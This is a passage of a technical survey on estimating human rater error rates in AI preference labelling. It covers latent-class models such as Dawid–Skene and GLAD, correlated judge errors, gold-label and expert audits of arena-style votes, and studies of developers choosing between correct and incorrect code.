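The standard method for larger panels comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), a paper on estimating errors in patient records. The model gives each item a hidden true label and each rater a table whose entry C_tk is the probability that the rater records label k when the true label is t. For preference data, the labels might be "first answer better", "second answer better" and "tie", so each table has nine entries. The model assumes that the raters' errors are independent given the true label.

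If the true labels were known, anyone could fill in the tables by counting. If the tables were known, anyone could work out the probable true labels. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Give each item a provisional probability for every possible true label, for example the share of its raters who chose that label.
2. Fill in each rater's table as if those probabilities were correct. If a rater's items have a total probability of 60 of being truly "first", and 51 of that 60 falls on items where the rater recorded "first", the entry is 51/60 = 0.85. The average probability of each true label gives its overall frequency, π_t.
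3. Recompute each item's probabilities. For each possible true label t, multiply π_t by the table entry for every label the item received, then rescale so that the results add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round raises the likelihood of the observed labels under the model or leaves it unchanged, but the process may settle on a local maximum instead of the best solution overall.

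In Step 3, a good rater can outweigh two weaker ones. The three raters above have accuracies of 0.92, 0.78 and 0.71. If rater 1 chooses the first answer, the others choose the second, and both answers were equally likely to be right beforehand, the weight for the first is 0.92 × 0.22 × 0.29 = 0.059 and the weight for the second is 0.08 × 0.78 × 0.71 = 0.044. The first answer therefore has a 57% chance of being right, even though two of the three raters chose the second.

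When its assumptions hold, Dawid–Skene can recover more true labels than majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre annotators, with three labels per item. Majority vote recovered 85.4% of the true labels, and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7%.

### Item difficulty and a second population

In the Dawid–Skene model a rater has the same error rates on every item. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added item difficulty in a model called GLAD. The probability that rater i labels item j correctly is

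1 / (1 + exp(−α_i·β_j)),

where α_i is the rater's ability and 1/β_j is the item's difficulty. A rater with α = 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1 and 55% of the time when β = 0.1. In a simulation with equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of images, against 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote.

The gain was smaller on real data. Whitehill and colleagues collected 3,572 crowd labels on whether 160 photographs showed a smile of real enjoyment or a social smile, and compared the labels inferred from them with those of two certified experts. GLAD matched the experts on 78% of the images and majority vote on 72%. GLAD's labels differed from the experts' on more than a fifth of the images, even though it models difficulty and had an average of 22 crowd labels per image.

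The way GLAD defines difficulty may be part of the reason. As an item gets harder, the accuracy of a rater with positive ability approaches 50% but never falls below it, so the model cannot represent a question that competent raters usually get wrong.

*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two raters can be enough to estimate error rates if they label items from two populations. There are six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences), and each population supplies three independent frequencies, so there are as many frequencies as unknowns. The method requires that the raters' errors be independent given the truth, that each rater's error rates be the same in both populations, and that the prevalences differ. A rater's share of positive labels changes between the populations by δ_j (the rater's true positive rate minus its false positive rate)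 times the difference in prevalence, so the second population adds no information if the prevalences are equal.

Preference data rarely meet these conditions. When answers appear in random order, the first is the better one about half the time in any population, so the prevalences don't differ. A researcher could instead have raters judge single answers from a weak model and a strong one, which differ in how often they are correct. But the strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would make the raters' error rates differ too.

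### Applying the model to preference labels

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) fitted the Dawid–Skene model to only the helpfulness judgments in MultiPref and in a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps the individual ratings.

MultiPref's 227 raters supplied an average of about 184 labels each. If the work had been divided evenly, any two raters would have had only two or three response pairs in common, far too few for the three-rater formula. Dawid–Skene can still run because it compares each rater with a pooled estimate of the truth, but for any one response pair that estimate depends largely on three other people's labels. Most raters' reliability scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8. A long tail had scores below 0.4, which the researchers attributed mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs.

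HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list as a stand-in. This gave them six "raters" with scores from 0.479 to 0.699. They found that some positions had consistently more generous ratings than others, but they don't claim to have identified individuals. Each position probably mixes ratings from many people, so its score is weak evidence of how often any one person is wrong.

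Each score averages a rater's estimated accuracy on three kinds of pair: first better, second better and tie. A rater who always identifies the better answer but never records a tie would score (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67, so the mean scores of 0.646 for MultiPref and 0.617 for HelpSteer2 don't imply that more than a third of the labels are wrong. A rater who was given harder pairs can also look less reliable. Huang and colleagues say that joint estimation accounts for difficulty, but their model has no term for it.

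Huang and colleagues wanted better training data, so they replaced the majority labels with the inferred ones, dropped inferred ties, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. In MultiPref, 29% of pairs were inferred ties, compared with 12% under simple aggregation. They then trained models by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, corrected for answer length, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. With the weighting but without the reliability model, it was 35.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the result on Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. These results suggest that the inferred labels can be more useful for training, but they don't test whether the estimated error rates are right, because the researchers had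 no gold labels to compare them with.

### When there is no single right answer

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item has one true label and counts any other label as a rater error, so its error rates combine rater mistakes with differences caused by ambiguous instructions or personal values. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates these three sources because their remedies differ. Retraining may help a careless rater, but ambiguous instructions need rewriting.

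Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, examined the consequences on two sets of content-safety ratings, DICES-990 and DICES-350, in which well over 50 people had rated each item as safe or unsafe. Kohli fitted the model to between 3 and 20 labels per item and compared the result with the split in the full panel. The model assigned a probability above 99% to one label for 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other, even though the panels were often divided. It estimated that raters correctly labelled unsafe items 78% to 83% of the time, but safe items only 50% to 61% of the time. Kohli concludes that the model had treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

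Sparse data probably doesn't explain the result. The average rater in DICES-990 had labelled only about 40% of the items, but the result was the same on DICES-350, where nearly every rater had labelled nearly every item. A more basic limitation, which Kohli acknowledges, is that using the panel's split as the reference assumes the split is worth preserving. Someone who believes each item really is safe or unsafe could reply that the model was working as intended.

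Safety ratings aren't preference labels, but the same thing could easily happen with matters of taste. Suppose 70% of raters prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer brief ones. On pairs that differ mainly in length, the model will tend to treat the longer answer as better and the minority's labels as mistakes. It will then give the minority's labels less weight everywhere, including on technical pairs where those raters may know more than the majority.

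*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) offers a way to decide when the assumption is reasonable. When raters are asked whether an output is true, their labels are evidence about a fact, and agreement suggests that they are converging on a real standard. When the goal is to learn what a population prefers, agreement is the wrong test. A researcher studying wrong answers should therefore fit the model to labels from raters who were asked about truth. To estimate the wrong-choice rate, the researcher should also use only mixed pairs (one right answer and one wrong), because on a pair of wrong answers the hidden "true" label is just whichever answer raters tend to favour.

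### Shared errors

Independence is the assumption that matters most for misleading questions. In the earlier example, where one item in five misleads nearly everyone, any two raters agree 82% of the time. The three-rater formula gives an accuracy of 90% for each rater, but their true accuracy is 74%.

Neither adding raters nor testing the model's fit would reveal that this panel is being fooled. On the misleading items, each rater independently chooses the wrong answer 90% of the time. If those wrong answers were actually right, a panel with 90% accuracy on every item would produce the same data. With four or more raters, there are more observed frequencies than unknowns, so a researcher can test the model's fit, but this panel's data would fit however many raters it had.

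Errors that only some of the raters share can make the best rater look like the worst. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and two crowd raters are each right 70% of the time. The crowd raters judge by the same surface features, so they agree with each other on 90% of pairs, while each agrees with the expert on 66%. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 95% for each crowd rater and 68% for the expert. Walter and Irwig warned more generally that an observer may appear less skilled only because the others make correlated errors.

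It is hard to measure how strongly human raters' errors are correlated on difficult preference pairs, because doing so requires gold labels. There are more data on language models used as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten such judges on 1,133 preference pairs from a benchmark with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.206 between their errors. If n judges have an average error correlation ρ, they provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. People may well share fewer errors than language models do, but three human raters with a correlation of 0.2 would still provide only about as much evidence as two independent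 ones.

Such clusters don't prove that the judges share a particular weakness. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that they can also arise because some items are harder than others. Either cause breaks the assumption of independent errors used to estimate accuracy.

The labels alone don't determine how large the correction should be. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point for three judges and proposes reporting a range of estimates for different assumed amounts of dependence. In its simulated example, the true share of positive items is 0.525, and the estimate assuming independence is 0.502. Allowing for half the actual dependence gives a range of 0.457 to 0.547, and allowing for all of it gives 0.413 to 0.597. The limit on dependence has to come from another source, such as items that humans have checked.

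### What gold labels and covariates can repair

A few gold labels solve some of these problems. They show whether raters do better than chance, and they can make up for a missing third rater. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran Dawid–Skene with only two raters, both language models, by starting the algorithm from 400 human gold labels and adding a prior that the raters are usually right.

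*HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses gold labels from earlier rounds of evaluation to help estimate ordinary raters' error rates. The algorithm compares raters' labels with the gold label where an item has one, and otherwise averages over the possible true labels, as Dawid–Skene does. It then applies the estimated error rates to a new round with no gold labels. This works only if every rater in the new round also took part in the earlier ones and their error rates haven't changed. The second condition is doubtful if the new questions are harder.

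HERO also uses covariates, which are known features of the items, such as the type of prompt. The historical dataset is much larger than the new one, so it gives a more precise average for these features. Ruan and colleagues use that average to reduce random variation in the new estimate, but this doesn't correct a mistake that all the raters share.

Covariates are more useful against shared errors when they identify the suspect questions in advance. In the example with 74% accuracy, suppose a researcher knows that the misleading fifth consists of long programs. Fitting the model to those items separately would still give an estimated accuracy of 90%, since the raters agree as often on them as on the other questions. But a few gold labels on those items would show that the raters are right only about 10% of the time.

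Without such a feature, 200 randomly chosen gold labels would put a rater's accuracy at about 74%, with a standard error of three points, which is enough to rule out 90%. The researcher should keep this estimate separate from the model, because fitting the same 200 pairs jointly with 9,800 unchecked ones would move it almost all the way back to 90%. The 200 pairs also need to be chosen at random, because a sample of disputed pairs would contain no unanimous mistakes.

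Gold labels can also contain the errors they are meant to detect. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) notes that recent work on combining language-model judges treats human reference labels as trustworthy and does not account for errors that humans and judges share. If a polished but wrong proof convinces both the crowd raters and the expert who supplies the gold label, the comparison will count the raters' mistake as a correct choice.

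## Checking raters against experts, known answers and planted errors

An auditor who wants gold labels for hard questions can ask experts to relabel pairs that other raters have already judged, give raters questions with known answers, or insert errors into good answers and see whether raters notice. Each method misses some kinds of mistakes. The people who supply the gold labels also make mistakes, which can make raters look better or worse than they are.

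### Three audit designs

In an expert audit, experts judge a sample of the pairs that raters have labelled, ideally without seeing the raters' choices. This tests the labels that developers use, on real prompts. It misses any wrong answer that also fools the expert, and it can count a difference of taste as an error. On public voting sites, the rater usually wrote the prompt, so an expert who relabels the pair may misunderstand what the rater wanted.

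With known answers, the auditor can score raters without asking an expert to judge each pair. But questions with known answers may not resemble those that developers can't check automatically, where human labels matter most. The known answer may also cover only part of what makes a response correct. A solution can reach the right number through a faulty argument, and a program can pass every test and still contain a bug.

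Many projects ask only very easy questions of this kind, as attention checks. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a site where visitors compared answers from anonymous models. In its second stage, voters passed 161 of 167 attention checks. If inattentive voters guess between two options, they pass about half the checks, so six failures suggest about 12 inattentive responses, or 7%. The checks show that most voters were paying attention, but an attentive voter can still prefer a polished wrong answer.

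To plant an error, the auditor takes an answer that experts have checked and changes something, such as a sign in a proof or a condition in a program. The auditor can make as many mixed pairs as needed this way and knows exactly where each error is. Experiments with planted bugs in code follow this design.

The main weakness of planted errors is that they may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make. Suppose raters miss 10% of plain slips and 60% of subtle errors. If 80% of the planted errors are plain slips and the rest are subtle, raters will miss 20% of all planted errors. If only 20% of the model's errors are plain slips, the same raters will miss 50% of all the model's errors. The auditor can correct for this difference by reweighting the results, but only for kinds of error that someone has already noticed in the model's answers.

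Planted errors probably overstate how well raters catch the mistakes of a model trained with RLHF, because the common mistakes that are easiest to plant became rarer in Wen and colleagues' programming model after that training. Raters can also find a planted error more easily if the auditor shows the original answer next to the altered copy, since only one line differs. Pairing the altered answer with a correct one written independently is safer.

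### How many items an audit needs

If an auditor checks n mixed pairs and raters choose wrongly on a share e of them, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n).

With 200 mixed pairs and e = 0.2, the margin is 5.5 points, so the true rate is plausibly between about 15% and 25%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

Experts usually have to judge many more than n pairs. If 18% of pairs are mixed, they must judge about 1,100 randomly chosen pairs to find 200 mixed ones. The formula also assumes that the labels are independent. If 20 raters each judge 10 of the 200 pairs, and errors by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the labels carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the margin rises to 7.6 points.

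Sampling by difficulty makes better use of the experts' time. Suppose raters err on 5% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones, and a fifth of the pairs are hard. They then choose wrongly on 12% of all pairs.

| | 200 pairs at random | 100 easy and 100 hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs in the sample | about 40 | 100 |
| Margin on the hard pairs' error rate | 15 points | 10 points |
| Margin on the overall error rate | 4.5 points | 3.9 points |

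The auditor has to weight the two groups by their true shares when calculating the overall rate. Without the weights, the second sample would give 22.5% instead of 12%.

In *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) tested a version of this idea at Apple, on ratings of search results rather than preference labels. They trained a model to predict which labels an expert auditor would overturn, using features such as the annotator's past error rate and the time spent on the task. For music searches, auditors would catch 80% of the errors by checking the roughly 3,000 labels the model ranked most likely to be overturned, compared with about 5,000 labels chosen at random.

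Auditing the most suspicious labels first finds errors to correct, but Peters and colleagues warn that it gives an error rate that is much too high. Weighting can't fix this if the auditor never checks the labels ranked as safe. An auditor who wants both corrections and an unbiased estimate can give every label some known chance of selection, with a higher chance for suspicious ones. Peters and colleagues also recommend showing the selected labels in random order, since auditors may be quicker to overturn a label if they know the most suspicious ones come first.

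Judging an individual annotator takes more checks than many projects can make. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed that an annotator pays attention to a share η of the items and chooses at random on the rest. They asked how many items an expert must inspect to tell a fully attentive annotator from one whose η is below a threshold, such as 80%. On three of four preference datasets, it took between 100 and 500 items to reduce the combined risk of passing a careless annotator and failing a careful one to a reasonable level. This figure is optimistic because it assumes the test can use the true share of people who would prefer each answer. The fourth dataset, Skywork, needed far fewer items because most of its pairs have a clear winner.

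Liu and colleagues' formula for a simpler test, which only counts how often the annotator agrees with the expert, shows why clear pairs help so much. The expected agreement is (1 + cη)/2, where c is 1 if attentive people always agree and 0 if their preferences are unrelated. If c = 1, a fully attentive annotator (η = 1) agrees with the expert every time, while one with η = 0.8 agrees 90% of the time and has less than a 5% chance of agreeing on all of 29 items. If c = 0.4, the two agreement rates are 70% and 66%, and it takes about 1,500 items to tell the annotators apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

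Instead of an expert check, Liu and colleagues suggest giving annotators some items twice, a test that Ghafouri and colleagues also proposed. It needs no expert, so differences of taste between annotator and expert can't affect the result. But both tests measure carelessness, not the tendency to be fooled. An attentive annotator in this model reports a sincere preference, and that preference may be for a wrong answer that looks right.

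### Public votes and expert judgments

Several projects have compared votes from public websites with expert judgments. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a user enters any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sampled 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two Berkeley graduate students relabelled them without knowing which model had written which answer. They used search engines to check facts and took three to five minutes per comparison on average. At that pace, an expert would need about 55 to 92 hours to judge the 1,100 pairs in the earlier example.

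Users agreed with the experts 72.8% to 83.1% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time on the Llama comparisons and 79.4% on the GPT-3.5 comparisons. Chiang and colleagues put the gap between these rates at 5 to 10 points and attribute most of it to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They think the experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts had no single right answer.

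The gap averages 14.5 points on the Llama comparisons but only 1 point on the GPT-3.5 comparisons, where one expert agreed more often with the users than with the other expert. With 160 comparisons, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so some of this difference may be chance. The win rates give the researchers' explanation some support, because both experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to each rival more often than users did, by 6 to 13 points. Random voting mistakes would produce this pattern, since they pull any win rate towards 50%, but so would a difference in taste between users and graduate students.

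*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar check for models that answer questions about images, using votes from February to September 2024. Three PhD students labelled 100 comparisons. With ties left out, the students agreed with users 72% of the time and with each other 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%.

Chou and colleagues also calculated model scores from a larger set of 516 expert labels, which had a correlation of 0.88 with the scores from user votes. A high correlation between scores is little evidence that individual votes are accurate, since random mistakes largely cancel out when many votes are combined. They don't always cancel out enough to identify the best model. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing less than 0.3% of the ratings was enough to change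 the top-ranked model on most of the platforms studied.

In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a site where users can run both models' programs before voting. The ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were among the leading ones when the site opened in February 2025. Two programmers with more than five years of experience ran all the code in 470 sessions and relabelled them, with up to 10 minutes for each session.

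| Audit | Voters with each expert | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% |
| VisionArena, ties left out | 72% on average | 77% |
| BigCodeArena | 80.4%, 86.0% | 83.2% |

The BigCodeArena voters agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, but they weren't an ordinary crowd, since they included 15 recruited volunteers, 12 of whom had at least three years of Python experience. The sample also came only from sessions in which the code had been run, so the result doesn't show how well raters judge code they have only read. Zhuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often misjudged such code. They attribute the remaining disagreements mainly to pairs in which both programs worked but handled input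 or errors differently.

MultiPref allows a more direct comparison, because two crowd raters and two experts judged every pair. *Whose Gold?* compared the two groups on pairs where the raters within each group agreed. The groups often disagreed with each other about individual pairs, but replacing one group's labels with the other's didn't change the ranking of the six models.

Careless mistakes alone would produce some of these disagreements. If crowd raters were right 80% of the time and experts 90%, with independent errors, the two groups would contradict each other on about 7% of the pairs on which each group was unanimous. A much higher rate would mean that members of a group share either errors or tastes. MultiPref may help to distinguish shared errors from shared tastes because, according to *ResponseRank*, its raters also recorded which answer was more truthful, and disagreements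 about truthfulness are less likely to be a matter of taste.

Later audits of public votes have produced very different results. For *SciArena* (2025), a site that compares answers to questions about scientific literature, three of the site's researchers reviewed 150 votes and kept 133. They judged 98 clearly reasonable, 23 ambiguous and 12 wrong, an error rate of 9% with a margin of about five points. Only one person reviewed each vote, and the categories describe the vote, so the reviewers must have known which answer had won. This may have made them more willing to accept it. The 9% also covers all votes, not just those on mixed pairs. If half the pairs were mixed and all 12 wrong votes fell on those, the wrong-choice rate would be about 18%.

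Surge AI reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells human annotation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free public votes are unreliable. Its post doesn't say who reviewed the votes or how they chose them. If Surge excluded ties, the votes were no more informative than coin tosses, which would disagree with any expert about half the time. If it counted a tie as a mismatch, the result is less extreme. With ties included, the VisionArena experts disagreed with users on 44% of comparisons and with each other on 41%.

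Surge's individual examples are easier to assess than its percentage. In one, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The areas are about 64 and 117 square inches, so the voter chose a wrong answer over a right one. The example shows that such votes occur, but not how often.

### Correcting for imperfect experts

An audit that treats the expert as always right blames the rater for every disagreement. If the auditor knows the expert's accuracy x and the errors are independent, the earlier relation for two unequal raters turns their agreement rate A into the crowd rater's accuracy a:

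a = (A + x − 1) / (2x − 1).

If x = 0.9 and A = 0.75, the crowd rater's accuracy is 0.65 / 0.8, or about 81%. The result depends heavily on x. The same 75% agreement implies an accuracy of 78% if the expert is right 95% of the time, and 92% if the expert is right 80% of the time.

When two experts relabel the same votes, the three-rater formula can estimate all three raters' accuracies at once. VisionArena reports only averages, so the calculation for its row treats all the experts as equally accurate.

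| Audit | Implied accuracy of voters | Implied accuracy of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, Llama-2-13B comparisons | 78% | 90%, 99% |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-3.5-Turbo comparisons | 87% | 83%, 95% |
| VisionArena | 80% | 87% |
| BigCodeArena | 91% | 87%, 94% |

In two of the four rows, the voters do better than one of the experts. These estimates come from small samples and assume that every pair has a right choice. They fit the explanation that users made more mistakes than experts in the Llama comparisons, but give it little support in the GPT-3.5 comparisons.

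Shared errors make the corrected figures too favourable to the raters. Let w be the share of pairs on which the crowd rater and the expert are both wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the agreement rate is A = a + x − 1 + 2w, whether or not their errors are independent. Rearranging gives

a = A + 1 − x − 2w.

With A = 0.75 and x = 0.9, the crowd rater's accuracy is 0.85 − 2w. If the errors are independent, w is about 0.02, which gives the 81% calculated above. If the crowd rater makes half of the expert's mistakes, w is 0.05 and the accuracy is 75%, the same as the uncorrected figure. If the crowd rater makes all of the expert's mistakes, w is 0.10 and the accuracy is 65%.

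The right value of w probably depends on the type of error. An expert with a search engine will catch an invented date that a hurried voter accepts. But a gap in a long proof may take hours to find, and an expert with five minutes is likely to miss it along with everyone else. The independence assumption is therefore least reliable on the hard questions the audit is meant to assess.

### Errors in gold labels

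Even carefully prepared gold labels can be doubtful or wrong. *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) compared crowd answers with EU-ADR, a collection of biomedical sentences in which three experts per item had marked the relationships between terms. The crowd's most popular answer matched the published one on 43 of 60 items, an apparent error rate of 28%. The crowd matched all 20 items on which the experts were unanimous, so all 17 mismatches were on items where one expert had disagreed with the other two. At least some of the apparent crowd errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

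A mistake can also affect every label of a certain type. For *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of false and overconfident answers from language models, two raters sorted the models' replies into categories that included "incorrect" and "abstained". Under the study's rules, a reply that only asked for missing information counted as an abstention, but both raters marked many such replies as incorrect. They did so on all 19 that they had both labelled, so they agreed perfectly on these replies. The researchers found the problem only when they compared the labels with the written rules. They then reviewed 468 replies with help from an AI system, changed 247 labels and replaced results they had already released.

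Errors in benchmark labels can also change which models look best. Peters and colleagues cite research that found that correcting the labels in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, would move less complex models up the ranking.

Wrong gold labels distort an audit most when raters rarely make mistakes. Suppose 5% of the gold labels are wrong, independently of the raters' mistakes. A true wrong-choice rate of 20% would appear as 23%, but a true rate of 2% would appear as almost 7%. At the 2% rate, most of the apparent mistakes would be errors in the gold labels.

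Auditors often deal with this by rechecking the items on which raters and gold labels disagree. This corrects the cases in which a rater's correct choice was counted as an error because the gold label was wrong, but not those in which the rater and the gold label were both wrong. If raters chose wrongly on 20% of pairs, including the 5% with wrong gold labels, the audit would report 15%, and the recheck would not cover the other 5%. To find those errors, auditors also have to recheck a random sample of the pairs on which raters and gold labels agree.

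## Error rates on code

Gold labels are easier to get for code than for most other answers, because a researcher can run the code. A test feeds the program an input and compares its output with the expected one. Neat formatting and a confident explanation might mislead both a rater and an expert reading the same answer, but they don't affect the test's result.

If a program passes its tests but contains a bug they missed, a rater who spots the bug and prefers the other program will seem to have made a mistake. Ordinary tests also don't check whether a program is fast or secure.

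### Choosing between a correct and an incorrect program

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct measurement of raters' error rates on code. Its benchmark, CodePrefBench, contains 660 pairs of programs drawn from two collections of short Python exercises with extensive tests. In each pair, one program is the human-written reference solution and the other is a language model's attempt that failed the tests.

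Two thirds of the 18 developers had degrees in computer science, and 95% had programmed for more than two years. Three developers judged each pair, taking 6.8 minutes each on average, and the majority vote counted as the answer. They rated their confidence as high on 68% of the correctness labels and very high on the other 32%.

The majority vote scored 84.9%, with half a point for each pair that had no clear winner. The published range of ±9.4 points implies that 18.8% of pairs had no clear winner. The majority therefore chose the correct program on about 75.5% of pairs and the incorrect one on about 5.7%, rather than the 15.1% that the score alone would suggest. The same calculation works for the benchmark's efficiency and security tasks.

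| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 660 | 352 | 207 |
| Source of the gold label | Tests | Count of processor instructions | Automatic security scanner |
| Published score | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Majority chose the better program | 75.5% | 69.6% | 22.7% |
| No clear winner | 18.8% | 10.6% | 73.9% |
| Majority chose the worse program | 5.7% | 19.8% | 3.4% |

The wrong-choice rate for correctness thus depends on how the developers would have judged the undecided pairs if forced to choose. If they had guessed at random, the rate would be 15.1%. If they had always chosen the wrong program because it looked better, the rate would be 24.5%.

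The 15.1% error rate is probably lower than in ordinary labelling, because the programs were short and nearly seven minutes is a long time to spend on two of them. The developers' notes also suggest that they could test the code by hand to check that it was correct.

Majority voting also reduces errors. If each developer is right with probability a on every pair, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 3a² − 2a³. With undecided pairs counted as coin tosses, a majority accuracy of 84.9% implies that a is about 75.5%, so a single developer would choose wrongly on about a quarter of the pairs. If the three developers always made the same mistakes, a single developer's error rate would be the same as the majority's, about 15%. The actual rate for a single developer is probably between these two figures.

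The researchers also removed all comments from the programs, because comments shouldn't affect whether code works and may make faulty code seem correct. They tested this on two language models they had trained to choose between programs. When they put the comments back, one model's accuracy on the correctness pairs fell from 63.0% to 59.1% and the other's from 59.5% to 53.3%. They didn't repeat the test with people, who may be more or less easily swayed.

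The way the researchers built the pairs may have given the developers another advantage. A person wrote every correct program and a model wrote every incorrect one, so a developer could have picked the right program by its style without finding the bug. Style could also have misled them if the model's code looked more professional. The choice wasn't easy for language models. The best one tested without further training chose correctly on 68.9% of pairs, and several small ones did no better than guessing. But an experienced programmer could still have noticed a cue that the models missed.

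The efficiency and security results show why undecided pairs need separate treatment. Security has the lowest score, but the developers rarely preferred the vulnerable program; on nearly three quarters of the pairs, they judged the two programs equally secure. They may sometimes have been right, since a scanner can flag code that is harmless in practice. They were more willing to choose on efficiency, and picked the slower program on a fifth of the pairs. None of their labels in either category were low-confidence, although they spent about nine minutes on each pair. Asking these developers how sure they were would therefore not have revealed the problem.

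### Answers with explanations

CodePrefBench measures how well developers judge code alone, but chatbots usually explain the code they write. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied answers that combine code and explanation. They gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They found at least one error in 52% of its answers. This count includes misused terminology as well as broken code, so some of the faulty answers would still have helped the person who asked.

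The researchers then gave 12 people eight of the questions, each with ChatGPT's answer and a human one in the same format. Eleven were students and one was a professional software engineer. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight questions. Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, or roughly two minutes per answer. They could run code and search the web, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or give it to ChatGPT.

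Participants failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. They rated the correctness of each answer separately, so this figure is closer to a false positive rate than to the rate of choosing the wrong answer from a pair. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong.

The 77% partly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers picked five questions that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and three it had answered correctly, so about 63% of the preferred ChatGPT answers would have been wrong even if participants had ignored correctness. It is more informative to estimate roughly how often participants chose a wrong answer over a correct one. They preferred a wrong ChatGPT answer in about 27% of all comparisons (0.35 × 0.77). If five eighths of the comparisons involved a wrong ChatGPT answer, and the human answers were all correct,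 participants chose the wrong answer in about 43% of the comparisons where only one answer was correct.

By the same calculation, participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 21% of the time when it was correct. Errors are unlikely to make answers more attractive in general, and with only 56 comparisons and eight questions, one or two appealing wrong answers could have produced this pattern. The 43% figure is therefore too uncertain to apply to other questions, although it fits the idea that people make more mistakes with two minutes and a fluent explanation than with seven minutes and code alone.

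In interviews, seven of the 12 participants said ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive explanations had led them to believe wrong answers, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing an error, but with a sample this small they could have detected only a strong one. Participants correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so some of their preferences may reflect their opinion of ChatGPT.

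Another study from the same year found the opposite preference. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023) asked 30 Java developers to compare ChatGPT's answers with the accepted or most popular answers on Stack Overflow. Two thirds of the developers had only one or two years of Java experience. Each judged ten pairs in 30 to 40 minutes without being told the sources. The developers preferred ChatGPT's answer in 203 of the 300 comparisons.

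The developers also said whether they thought each answer was correct, and which of the two was more readable and more informative. Their preferences correlated more strongly with readability (0.70) and informativeness (0.73) than with their view of whether ChatGPT's answer was correct (0.26), so developers may care more about presentation than about whether the code works.

Another explanation from the researchers is that most of the answers were correct, so correctness rarely distinguished them. Their figures support this. They judged none of the answers in their larger set of 130 questions fundamentally wrong, and the developers marked ChatGPT's answer as incorrect in only 29 of the 300 comparisons. Even if the developers had rejected all 29, the correlation between rejecting ChatGPT's answer and thinking it incorrect would have been only about 0.47, because they also rejected 68 answers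 that they hadn't marked as incorrect. The actual correlation of 0.26 is lower, but it doesn't show that the developers ignored correctness.

The study also has no gold labels. A developer fooled by a wrong answer would have marked it as correct and then preferred it, which would have raised the correlation between preference and marked correctness. The results are better evidence of how developers choose between two answers they believe are right than of how often they are fooled.

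### Finding planted bugs

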